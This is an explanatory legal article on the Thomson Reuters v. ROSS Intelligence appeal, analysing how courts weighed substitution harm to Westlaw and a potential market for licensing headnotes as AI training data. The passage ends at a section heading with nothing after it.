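# Harm to a licensing market for AI training data: the fourth fair-use factor in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

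## The dispute, the fair-use test and the ruling

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the legal publisher Thomson Reuters sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence for copyright infringement over the use of its editorial notes, known as headnotes, to train an AI search engine. On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. It held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS did not make fair use of them. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes the case as the first AI-training copyright case that a US appeals court has decided.

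Fair use is a defense in US law that permits some copying without a license. Courts weigh four factors, the fourth of which is the effect of the copying on the market for the copied work. Under that factor, the Third Circuit counted harm to Thomson Reuters's research service, Westlaw, and to a potential market in which the company could license headnotes as AI training data. Lawyers disagree about whether a lost training fee should count as harm, and the answer depends partly on what ROSS copied and why.

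### Westlaw, its headnotes and ROSS

Westlaw is an online database of court opinions and other legal material that lawyers pay to use. The Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) traces Westlaw back to the private publishers who printed American case law when the country had few official reporters. One of them, West Publishing, is now part of Thomson Reuters. Nobody owns court opinions, and Thomson Reuters disclaims any copyright in them. It claims copyright in what its editors add, including the headnotes and an index of legal topics called the Key Number System.

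A headnote is a short summary, written by a Westlaw editor, of one point of law in a judicial opinion. Headnotes appear above the opinion, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it summarizes. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language, but also to give enough context for a reader who does not have the opinion. Much of the later argument about originality stems from those instructions, because a headnote that stays closer to the court's words contains less of the editor's own work.

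ROSS began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who entered a competition to build something with IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in ordinary English instead of using the keyword and Boolean searches (terms joined by "and", "or" and "not") that legal databases relied on. The product they went on to sell, a rival to Westlaw, answered these questions only with passages from a bank of about ten million judicial opinions. It was not generative AI, which produces new text or images.

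ROSS's machine-learning program improved by analyzing inputs paired with outputs, so ROSS needed legal questions paired with passages that did or did not answer them. According to the trial court, the District of Delaware, ROSS first asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, which worked with a subcontractor, Morae Global, to write about 25,000 training memos.

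Each memo posed one legal question and offered four to six passages from judicial opinions in response. The writers had to include at least one passage of each of four grades:

- "great", for a passage that answered the question completely
- "good", for one that mostly answered it
- "topical", for one that answered it somewhat
- "irrelevant", for one that did not answer it

The writers drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions because headnotes gave them "an easy way" to frame one, a phrase Montgomery-Reeves quotes from the record. According to the law firm Finnegan, LegalEase gave its freelance lawyers a guide to turning headnotes into questions, which included a warning not to simply copy and paste.

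The "great" passage in a memo was usually the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote behind the question. ROSS's system therefore learned partly from Westlaw editors' judgment about which passages support which points of law, but the court based its finding of infringement on the wording of the questions.

### One headnote from opinion to search result

The example below is invented. No court wrote this opinion, and no Westlaw editor wrote this headnote.

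| Stage | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Judicial opinion | "One who remains upon the premises when his term has run, and from whom the lessor continues to take payment, holds thereafter from month to month." |
| Headnote | "A landlord's acceptance of rent from a tenant who stays after the lease expires creates a month-to-month tenancy." |
| Memo question | "Does a landlord's acceptance of rent from a tenant who stays after the lease expires create a month-to-month tenancy?" |
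| "Great" passage | The sentence from the opinion above |
| "Good" passage | A sentence from another opinion: taking rent after the lease ends creates a new tenancy, of a length the court does not state |
| "Topical" passage | A sentence on the damages that a tenant owes for staying too long |
| "Irrelevant" passage | A sentence on who must repair a leaking roof |

ROSS converts the memo into a machine-readable format, which gives the program four training examples. Each contains the same question, one passage and that passage's grade. From thousands of such memos, the program learns patterns that distinguish responsive passages from unresponsive ones.

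Later, a lawyer types, "My client's landlord kept cashing the rent checks after the lease ran out. What kind of tenancy is that?" The system searches its ten million opinions and returns the passages that fit best, perhaps from a court in another state whose opinions no memo writer opened. The results contain only judges' words, not the headnote. The copying happened long before, when a memo writer turned the headnote into a question.

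### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that courts weigh together. In plain words they are:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A court looks at what the copier wanted the material for, and at whether the use was commercial.
2. The nature of the copied work. Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, and unpublished work more strongly than published work.
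3. The amount taken. A court compares it with the whole work and considers whether the copier's purpose required that much.
4. The effect on the market. A court considers harm to the potential market for the copied work, or to its value.

Most disputes over the first factor are about whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. The more transformative the use, the more the factor favors the copier. The Supreme Court limited this argument in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). If a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or a highly similar one, the first factor will probably count against the copier unless there is some other justification for copying. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge in ROSS took guidance from *Warhol*. Montgomery-Reeves also faults ROSS for using the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

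Only months earlier, the Third Circuit had ruled for a commercial copier under the same test, at an early stage of the suit. UpCodes, a for-profit company, published technical standards that governments had incorporated into law. The organization behind the standards asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying while the suit went on. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the trial court refused. It found that publishing the standards to give the public access to the law was transformative and that the standards, as part of the law, were mainly factual. It also found that copying them whole was reasonable because the law had adopted them whole, and that the evidence of market harm was equivocal. The Third Circuit affirmed in April 2026.

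That case differed from ROSS's in what was copied, although the decision looked promising for ROSS because both companies made legal material easier to find. UpCodes copied text that had become law. A headnote is a private editor's description of the law, which is available without the headnote.

### From the 2020 complaint to the 2026 opinion

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. Thomson Reuters alleged copyright infringement and interference with its contracts. ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, but the case continued.

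The case went to Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in the District of Delaware. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a judge may grant when no important fact is in dispute. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Judge Bibas largely refused because too many critical facts were still in dispute. On February 11, 2025, he changed his mind on the fourth factor and other issues, and granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment. He held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it.

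Judge Bibas reached that number by comparing the headnotes, the memo questions and the judicial opinions. An expert for ROSS had stated that for a batch of 2,830 headnotes, the matching memo questions closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the underlying opinions. Bibas went through the batch himself and found that for 2,243 of the headnotes, the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that the writer had copied.

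The comparison has to include the opinion because anyone may copy an opinion. If a question resembled both the headnote and the opinion, the memo writer could have taken the words from the court. In the invented example above, the question repeats the headnote almost word for word, while the judge wrote of a "lessor", "premises" and a "term" that had "run", so the words must have come from the headnote. The 2,243 headnotes are therefore only the clearest cases. The count leaves out 587 headnotes from the same batch and does not show how many the memo writers used in all.

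A party must usually wait until a case ends to appeal. Federal law makes an exception, called an interlocutory appeal, for important legal questions that a trial judge certifies and an appeals court agrees to hear. Both sides wanted one here, and the trial court gave permission on April 4, 2025 (Moreno, 2025, *Westlaw Rival Gets Early Appeal Of 1st Fair Use AI Ruling*). The court certified two questions: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. ROSS never contested the Key Number System in its briefs, and the Third Circuit did not address it.

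ROSS filed its opening brief in September 2025. After the UpCodes decision, the Third Circuit gave each side fourteen days and seven pages to explain what that decision meant for the appeal, in an order dated April 27, 2026 (docket, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). The judges heard argument on June 11. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion for a panel that also included Judges Restrepo and Bove. The court filed it under seal on September 29 and released it the next day.

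ROSS then asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The Third Circuit refused on December 2, and ROSS's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

### Originality and the first three factors

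ROSS first argued that copyright did not protect the headnotes. Copyright covers only original expression, and ROSS argued that a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding is not original. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) replied that headnotes are more than quotations and have not "merged" with the facts they report. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. The Third Circuit agreed with Thomson Reuters, because deciding which points of law mattered and how to word them was enough to meet the low bar for originality. The ruling on merger drew immediate criticism, notably in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

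On the first factor, ROSS relied on the fact that its system, unlike Westlaw, never showed headnotes to anyone. It asked the court whether fair use protects "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine with "only non-infringing outputs", as reproduced in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Brinsa reports that the court accepted that this intermediate step "arguably" made a slight difference, but gave far more weight to the end product. Thomson Reuters uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a platform for the same purpose. The opinion, as quoted by Brinsa, therefore called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

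The judges had signaled this view in June. LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026) describes them repeatedly asking ROSS's lawyer, Davies, how the product differed from Westlaw for users. Davies focused on invention instead. In the transcript on the Third Circuit's docket (2026), he told the panel that Thomson Reuters had since paid for "the same fundamental technology that we invented", and that this was part of why the use was fair. This is a reasonable point about who advanced the field, but it helps ROSS little under *Warhol* because a new technique can still serve the same purpose as the original work.

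ROSS also relied on two groups of earlier cases that copiers had won, but by Brinsa's account the court distinguished both. Google had scanned whole libraries to build its book search, but people used that tool for something other than reading the books, and it could lead them to buy copies. ROSS's tool sent nobody to Westlaw. In the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*, the copying was necessary to reach functional parts of a program that copyright does not protect, or to make programs work together. ROSS had no such need, because its contractors could have written their questions from the roughly ten million free opinions it had. They used headnotes because it was quicker, and Brinsa quotes the court as writing that "ease is not a justification for copying."

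Headnotes summarize court opinions, which are free to copy, so ROSS had a lawful substitute for nearly everything it took. This is probably the most damaging fact for ROSS in the case. It is also unusual, because a developer that wants to train on novels or news photographs has no comparable free source.

The court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters in fair use, counted against ROSS. Brinsa describes a footnote about attempts to get access to Westlaw. ROSS tried to use the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after hearing that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account and hid that he worked for a competitor.

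The second factor slightly favored ROSS because Thomson Reuters had already published the headnotes and they are largely factual. This is compatible with the holding on originality, despite some tension between them. A text can contain enough of an editor's choices to qualify for copyright and still be largely factual, and others have somewhat more freedom to copy factual works.

On the third factor, ROSS Intelligence (2025) had argued in its opening brief that it used an insubstantial percentage of Westlaw's headnotes, 0.08 percent of 28 million. That is a little over 22,000 headnotes, so the figure appears to cover everything the memo writers drew on. The 2,243 headnotes in the judgment are only about 0.008 percent. The percentage did not persuade the court, which considered whether ROSS took more than it needed. It found that ROSS had, because the opinions were freely available and ROSS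 had no transformative purpose. The court added that each headnote is a complete work in itself. On that view, Westlaw's total number of headnotes is irrelevant, because ROSS took the whole of every headnote it copied. Judge Bibas had given this factor to ROSS in 2025, so the appeal raised the number of factors in Thomson Reuters's favor from two to three.

### Matters outside the ruling

The court did not decide whether training a generative model is fair use. ROSS's system could only return passages that judges had already written, so ROSS could not argue, as a chatbot developer can, that its copying led to new expression.

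The Third Circuit also expressly left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. Judge Bibas had thought in 2025 that it could, because an editor who picks one sentence out of a long opinion has still made a choice. But his method of selecting the 2,243 ruled out verbatim headnotes. He kept only headnotes whose matching questions differed sharply from the opinion, and a question that closely tracked a verbatim headnote would have closely tracked the opinion too.

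## Showing that ROSS's product harmed Westlaw itself

The simplest kind of market harm is substitution harm, in which customers switch from the owner's product to the copier's and the owner loses sales. The judges turned to it almost at once when they heard the appeal in June 2026. ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, had spoken only a few sentences when Judge Restrepo told him, "Talk to me about Factor 4" (hearing transcript, Third Circuit, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2026). Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report that the panel spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a market substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

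The two sides disagreed about how much weight the fourth factor should carry. Dale Cendali, who argued for Thomson Reuters, cited the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Harper & Row* to argue that it is the most important of the four. She added that she knew of no copier who had lost the first and fourth factors and still won. When the judges asked Davies about losing those two factors, he said ROSS should still win because the test weighs several factors. The legal scholar Matthew Sag (2025) gives Davies some support in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, where he reads the Supreme Court's recent cases as avoiding a rigid ranking. The ranking made little difference in the end because ROSS also lost the third factor on appeal.

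### Who had to prove harm, or its absence

Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the copier has to prove it. Thomson Reuters argued in its brief that ROSS could not meet this burden on any of the four factors. At the hearing, Cendali said the UpCodes decision, issued two months earlier, had confirmed that the copier must show there was no market harm. If so, Thomson Reuters could win the fourth factor without proving that it had lost any subscriptions.

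The rule had already hurt ROSS in the trial court. Judge Bibas ruled against ROSS in 2025 because the company had not offered enough evidence that its product was not a market substitute, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). He also found its evidence insufficient on the potential market for training data.

Davies accepted that ROSS had the burden of proof, but said Thomson Reuters still needed to "come forward with some evidence" of significant harm. Judge Bove asked for the basis for that requirement. Davies answered that ROSS had made an argument and Thomson Reuters had to refute it. He added that the best evidence would be Westlaw's subscriber numbers, and asked how ROSS could be expected to produce those.

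Proving that something did not happen is hard, and harder when the other side keeps the records. But parties to an American civil suit can demand documents from each other before trial, so ROSS may have been able to get Westlaw's figures. ROSS also knew who its customers were and could have asked them what they used before and whether they still used it.

Bove's doubt about the burden was narrow and concerned the choice of market, not the evidence of harm. He told Cendali that which market the fourth factor covers is a "distinct legal question", and he was not sure that anyone bears a burden on it "as opposed to just who's right". He agreed that there is a burden of evidence once the court has settled the market. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes the court as questioning whether the burden should drive the analysis at all, which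 goes further than the transcript does. Bove later reminded Davies that precedent put the burden on ROSS, and Davies replied, "Sure. It's ours."

Bove's distinction is sensible. A judge can use the burden of proof to resolve doubts about facts, such as whether customers left Westlaw, but not to decide whether the statute is concerned with Westlaw's customers or with buyers of headnotes. Thomson Reuters therefore had to win the argument over which market matters on its merits, however weak ROSS's evidence was.

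In the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves writes that "undisputed evidence" showed that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor". Because that evidence was undisputed, the burden of proof probably mattered little in deciding whether the two companies competed. It matters more in deciding whether the copying caused any of the lost sales, where the parties had very different views.

### Headnotes or legal-research platforms

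Bove described the parties as "sort of worlds apart" on the relevant market. ROSS said it was the market for headnotes, and Thomson Reuters said it was the market for legal-research platforms.

ROSS started from the text of Section 107, which refers to the market for, or value of, "the copyrighted work". Davies argued for ROSS that the copyrighted work here is the headnote, and that nobody buys a headnote. ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* adds that Thomson Reuters does not offer headnotes as a separate search product. ROSS therefore argued that it could not have harmed a market for headnotes, because none existed.

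Suppose ten law firms each pay $30,000 a year for Westlaw, and all ten cancel and subscribe to ROSS. If the market is research platforms, as Thomson Reuters defines it, Thomson Reuters has lost $300,000 a year. If the market is headnotes, as ROSS defines it, Thomson Reuters has lost nothing, because none of those firms ever bought a headnote separately, and the loss would still be nothing if a thousand firms had left. Evidence about customers is therefore irrelevant under ROSS's definition, but close to conclusive under Thomson Reuters's once ROSS admits that it was competing for them.

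ROSS's reading fits the words "copyrighted work" well enough, but it has an odd consequence for the many works that reach the public only as part of something larger, such as an encyclopedia entry or a newspaper's daily crossword. Under ROSS's rule, a rival newspaper could reprint the crossword every day without harming any market, provided that the first newspaper never sold it separately. The statute also covers the value of a work, and a headnote has value if it helps persuade lawyers to pay for Westlaw. Cendali made much the same argument, saying that headnotes are part of Westlaw and that customers get the right to use them by subscribing. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Thomson Reuters's registered copyright likewise covers Westlaw and its content together.

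ROSS and the court were each somewhat inconsistent about what counts as the work. On the third factor, the amount copied, ROSS measured its copying against all 28 million headnotes, which made the share tiny. On the fourth, market harm, it treated each headnote as a work with its own market. The court did the reverse, treating each headnote as a complete work on the third factor and counting harm to Westlaw as a whole on the fourth. The court's combination is easier to defend because a complete work can make money as part of a larger product.

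At the hearing, Montgomery-Reeves suggested a precedent for this, the Third Circuit's *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista* (2003), which concerned previews of Disney films. As she described it, Disney's trailers had no market of their own either. But Disney used them to draw people to its website, where they might do other things, so copying the trailers reduced the website's value. Headnotes have a similar role in Westlaw, because lawyers subscribe to find cases and headnotes make cases easier to find.

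Davies replied that *Video Pipeline* was about reproduction, whereas ROSS's customers could not get headnotes from ROSS. That difference is real, but it bears on whether ROSS caused any harm and does not show that the court should have looked only at a market for headnotes.

ROSS also argued that the markets should be treated separately because its technology was new. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it was fair use for Google to copy parts of Oracle's Java software for its Android phones. Davies relied on the Court's description of Android as part of "a distinct and more advanced market" than Java's. Cendali answered that Oracle had not entered the smartphone market and seemed unlikely to, while Westlaw was already in the business ROSS entered.

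Cendali made the stronger case in this exchange, largely because Davies conceded a key similarity between the products. Bove asked him several times how ROSS would differ from Westlaw for a lawyer logging in to find a case. Davies said that users asked ROSS questions in plain English and that its answers were always quotations from opinions, so they could not be made up. But he also said that for a user looking for a case, "at some level, they're the same." The two products could therefore compete for the same subscription even if they worked very differently inside.

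Judge Bibas had changed his mind on this too. In the 2025 opinion, quoted in Sookman's *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (2025), he explained that he had once thought ROSS might have created a "brand-new research platform" with a different purpose from Westlaw's. Such a platform would not have been a market substitute, and he had left the question to a jury. By 2025 he thought the original market was "obvious", namely "legal-research platforms". His change of view shows how closely the fourth factor can follow the first. A court that sees a new purpose is likely to see a separate market, and Davies argued that the transformation "narrows the question in Factor 4". The Third Circuit saw almost no new purpose, and it also accepted the broader market when it counted harm to Westlaw.

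### The evidence that customers switched

Much of the evidence of substitution came from ROSS's own sales effort. ROSS ran ads comparing its platform with Westlaw, including one that read "ROSS or Westlaw?" Its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's. ROSS's executives hoped the platform would serve as a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched, according to Montgomery-Reeves.

Of these facts, only the firms' switching is direct evidence of an effect on Westlaw, and in her account of the facts Montgomery-Reeves refers only to "some" firms, without giving a number. The ads and hopes show what ROSS wanted, but a start-up can advertise against a market leader for years without taking a customer from it. The prices are a little more informative, since they suggest that ROSS expected to compete for the same budgets.

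Restrepo asked Cendali for her best evidence of market harm. She began with the burden of proof, then cited the advertising and said that ROSS had admitted taking market share and causing people to switch. She could not discuss some of the documents in open court. She also said that ROSS had accepted, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, that the two companies were competitors.

Davies called this material anecdotes and ads, and noted that the ads did not mention headnotes. He said Thomson Reuters should have to produce "real numbers". He added that the record contained contrary evidence, because some people had left ROSS and gone back to Westlaw.

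That last point helps ROSS less than Davies suggested. Customers who went back to Westlaw had tried ROSS in its place, and people switch like this when two products do the same job. Their return may show that Westlaw's losses were small or temporary, but it also confirms that the two services were substitutes.

When Restrepo asked whether ROSS was a direct competitor, Davies said, "It's a direct competitor, and that's great." He argued that copyright law should welcome competition. Because he conceded that ROSS competed directly, the evidence needed to show only that the competition had some effect, and a few firms switching was enough.

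ROSS closed its platform in 2021 and the losses were small, but Cendali argued that the fourth factor does not measure damages. Courts also ask what would happen if many others, or in her words "everybody and his brother", did what ROSS did. If every legal start-up could train on headnotes without paying, she argued, Thomson Reuters would have less reason to keep hiring and training people to write them. She said that LexisNexis, Westlaw's long-standing rival, had made the same argument in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters.

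The principle is sound, and it stops a small infringer from escaping because it is small. The prediction about headnotes is less certain. Thomson Reuters has long paid for headnotes out of subscriptions from lawyers who read them, and those lawyers could not read them on ROSS. The incentive to write headnotes would weaken only if tools trained on them drew away enough subscribers. Good tools may well do that, but it would then be unclear how much of the damage was due to the headnotes and how much to good search technology.

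### Lost sales without copied text

Showing that ROSS's product harmed Westlaw itself is the hardest part of the substitution argument. ROSS showed its customers only passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may publish. It did not offer headnotes, so no customer could have left Westlaw to get the same headnotes from ROSS. ROSS could therefore argue that Westlaw lost any sales to lawful competition, through better search or a different interface, and not to copied expression.

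Copyright law already separates these kinds of loss. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the dispute over Google's book search, the Second Circuit discussed a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography supplies the date, and the student no longer needs the biography. The author may have lost a sale, but only because the student learned a fact, which copyright does not protect. A lawyer who finds a free judicial opinion on ROSS, and so does not pay for Westlaw, seems to be in much the same position as the student.

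ROSS could also have told its contractors to write every question directly from the opinions. The program would still have learned from questions paired with graded passages. ROSS would have searched the same ten million opinions and charged the same prices, and perhaps the same law firms would have switched. If they had, Westlaw would have lost just as much, and Thomson Reuters would have had no copyright claim over the loss.

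Bove told Cendali that the competition seemed "a little disconnected from the use that we're talking about". She replied by listing the kinds of harm that Thomson Reuters alleged and returning to ROSS's marketing. Her reply established that ROSS was a rival but did not explain what the headnotes had contributed to the rivalry. Sag strongly criticizes the 2025 ruling but allows that its finding of market harm may be reasonable, because ROSS explicitly meant to compete. His argument has the same limit, since a company can intend to compete and take customers by lawful means.

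The court's answer is clearest in its discussion of the first factor, where it focused on the finished product rather than the training step. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves points out that the training served ROSS's research platform. On this reasoning, it does not matter that customers did not see the headnotes when they used the platform.

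This answers only part of the objection. It shows that hidden copying can count and connects the headnotes to the product that took Westlaw's customers, but it does not show that the product took more customers than it would have without the headnotes. The fourth factor concerns the effect of the use, and a benefit to ROSS's platform is not necessarily a loss to Westlaw.

The other half has to come from the facts, which are awkward for both parties. Cendali told the panel that ROSS's own experts had admitted that ROSS could have written its question-and-answer pairs without copying. That helps Thomson Reuters a lot on the first factor, because it leaves ROSS without a justification for copying, but it helps ROSS on the fourth. If ROSS could have built the same product lawfully, Westlaw might have lost the same customers anyway.

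Davies then lost much of this advantage when he explained why ROSS had used headnotes. He said it was under "huge time pressure" because start-ups have to raise money and move fast. If the headnotes saved time, ROSS probably reached the market sooner, or with a better product, than it otherwise would have. Some of the firms that switched may have done so during that head start. Westlaw would have lost those sales because of the copying, even though no customer saw a headnote.

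Thomson Reuters made the related argument in its brief that ROSS had reduced the value of Westlaw's content by taking away the company's exclusive ability to train its own AI on it. Cendali said the company had begun training on headnotes four years before ROSS existed, and the court's opinion mentions one result, a search function called WestSearch Plus. Davies objected that this tool only led from one headnote to another and did not find opinions. He also called the technology a 2011 algorithm that nobody had updated.

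Even an old algorithm can matter here, because if headnotes make a search tool better, Thomson Reuters paid editors to create an advantage over its rivals, and ROSS obtained the same advantage without paying for the editing. This explains better than the ads do how copying headnotes could hurt Westlaw. But the size of the advantage is unclear. Davies said that ROSS could have achieved the same result with any 0.08 percent of the headnotes. If so, no particular headnote mattered much, but ROSS might still have done worse without any.

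Nobody measured the head start at the hearing, so the burden of proof matters most here. If Thomson Reuters had to prove that the copying caused lost sales, the ads and the switching firms would be weak evidence. But ROSS had to prove the absence of harm, which meant showing that it would have won the same customers at the same time without the headnotes. Its lawyer's account of the time pressure suggests that it would not have. The court's finding of harm to Westlaw is therefore defensible, but it relies on the burden of proof more heavily than the long list of competitive conduct might suggest.

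It also makes the finding hard to apply to a case with different facts. A developer that could show an equally good, lawful version of its product, ready at the same time, could argue much more convincingly that the copying took no sales. ROSS never had to build such a version because using the headnotes was easier.

### ROSS's case for a public benefit

A court may weigh the benefits of copying against the harm. In the 2025 opinion that Sookman quotes, Bibas cited *Google v. Oracle* and said he would consider any "public benefits the copying will likely produce".

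ROSS Intelligence claimed several such benefits in its opening brief. It said that its search engine had increased access to justice and brought innovation to a market that lacked competition. It also argued that the engine used the same basic technology as other AI models, which need vast quantities of training data. A ruling for Thomson Reuters, it said, would therefore endanger America's lead in AI, and with it the country's economic success and national security. ROSS raised national security again in a letter to the court in March 2026. Other legal-technology companies supported ROSS in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), which argues that AI research tools serve the public interest and do not replace headnotes.

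The claim about access to law is the most concrete of these. Legal research is slow and expensive, and a tool that answers ordinary questions with real passages from opinions could help people who cannot afford much of a lawyer's time. But only the benefit that came from the copying counts. If ROSS could have built its tool from the opinions alone, the public would have had the tool anyway, and copying the headnotes only sped up the work. ROSS's best reply on lost sales, that the headnotes made no difference to Westlaw's customers, therefore undermines its argument that copying them greatly benefited the public.

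Bibas acknowledged in 2025 that the public benefits from access to the law but found this insufficient to tip the factor in ROSS's favor, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor*. Thomson Reuters went further in its appeal brief, arguing that ROSS "already had the law," so it did not copy from Westlaw to get access to it.

The argument from national security is weaker still, at least in this case. ROSS trained its system on about 25,000 memos, a tiny amount compared with the training data of the models whose future it invoked. Requiring ROSS to write its own questions would have taken some time and money, but it would not have deprived the country of a technology. Developers of larger models may have a better claim that they need copyrighted text, but ROSS had ten million free opinions. Thomson Reuters also replied that the lawsuit involved two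 AI companies, and that AI development had continued rapidly after Bibas ruled in its favor.

In September 2026, ROSS pointed the court to a US Department of Justice statement on AI to support its fair-use defense. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters told the court the statement did not support that defense. The department's views on what copyright law means do not bind a court, and a general position on AI would be weak evidence of whether law firms had left Westlaw. The panel ruled for Thomson Reuters later that month.

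Montgomery-Reeves answers the broader appeal to progress at the start of the opinion. She writes that ROSS presents the case as being about the future of AI legal technology, but that it is "no more than an ordinary copyright case". New technology often appears in copyright disputes, she adds, and the court regularly applies the same principles to it. ROSS therefore had to justify copying the headnotes as any other commercial copier would. It could not rely on the importance of AI in general, even if its search engine was useful.

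### Why UpCodes won on similar arguments

Davies opened the hearing by telling the panel that its unanimous UpCodes decision, issued two months earlier, required a ruling for ROSS. That decision had favored another business whose copying made the law easier to use.

UpCodes published the full text of technical standards, so a builder could read one without buying a copy from the organization that wrote it. ROSS, by contrast, published no headnotes. If the fourth factor depended on whether customers could see the copied text, UpCodes should have had more trouble with it than ROSS did.

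The trial court in UpCodes had found the evidence of market harm equivocal, but in ROSS the company admitted that it was a direct competitor, and some customers had switched. Davies argued that UpCodes obliged a copyright owner to supply "concrete numbers". But weak sales evidence is a bigger problem for a plaintiff seeking an early injunction. The standards organization in UpCodes had asked for a preliminary injunction, for which a plaintiff must usually show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Thomson Reuters was seeking judgment after both sides had gathered their evidence, against a defense that ROSS had to prove.

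Davies made a stronger point when he said that UpCodes "doesn't turn on burden". If the copier must prove the absence of harm, equivocal evidence should count against it. UpCodes still won, probably because the trial court found that the other three factors all favored it. A copier with that much support can win despite some doubt about market harm. In ROSS's case, the court found that only the second factor favored the copier, and only slightly.

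In the UpCodes case, the public benefit also came from the copying itself. People who have to obey a standard need its exact words, and UpCodes could not have supplied those without copying. ROSS's customers, by contrast, never saw the headnotes it had copied.

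## Whether a potential market for training licenses counts

Thomson Reuters also claimed what lawyers call licensing harm. ROSS had trained its system on headnotes without paying, and Thomson Reuters argued that it could have charged for that use. This loss did not depend on any law firm leaving Westlaw. According to MLex, Cendali told the panel at the June hearing that the company had lost subscribers and potential revenue from licensing AI training data because of ROSS. The claim's obvious weakness was that no outside company seems to have bought a license to train on headnotes.

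Section 107 refers to the "potential market" for a work, so an owner does not need to have made any sales. But the term needs a limit, because almost any use could earn a fee if the law required one, and an owner who could count every such fee would always win the fourth factor.

### How courts limit potential markets

The Supreme Court set the main limit on which potential markets count in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the music publisher Acuff-Rose refused permission. The Court held that the market for derivative uses, such as new versions of a song, includes only uses that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop."

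The phrase "in general" means a court looks at what creators of that kind of work normally do, not just at what the suing owner plans. Few songwriters would license a song that ridicules their own, so the Court held that there was no market for parody licenses that a parodist could harm. Ordinary rap versions were different because songwriters do license them. Acuff-Rose pointed out that 2 Live Crew had made a rap version and that another rap group had asked for a license. The Court did not accept this as evidence that the parody had harmed the market for rap versions, and sent the case back for better evidence.

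In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, also decided in 1994, a group of publishers sued the oil company Texaco after one of its scientists photocopied eight journal articles for his files. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held by two votes to one that lost license fees count as harm only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." The publishers had no conventional market for single articles, but companies could pay for permission to photocopy through the Copyright Clearance Center, so the majority counted the fees Texaco had not paid as harm. The dissenting judge thought this reasoning was circular, and ROSS raised the same objection.

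*Texaco* is closer to ROSS's case than *Campbell* is. Texaco's photocopies stayed inside the company and helped its scientists do their work, much as the training memos stayed inside ROSS. A training license is also more like a photocopying license than like permission to record a new version of a song, since the buyer pays to make and use copies that the public will never see. But Texaco could have paid through an existing system. ROSS had no such system, and Thomson Reuters had refused its request for a license. *Texaco* also does not bind the Third Circuit.

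Neither test is precise when a technology is new. A license that nobody sold ten years ago can't be called "traditional", and "reasonable" gives a judge broad discretion. For AI training data, most of the argument is about whether a market is "likely to be developed", which is a prediction. One question on which Judge Bibas changed his mind was whether a judge or a jury should make that prediction.

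### From a jury question in 2023 to an "obvious" market in 2025

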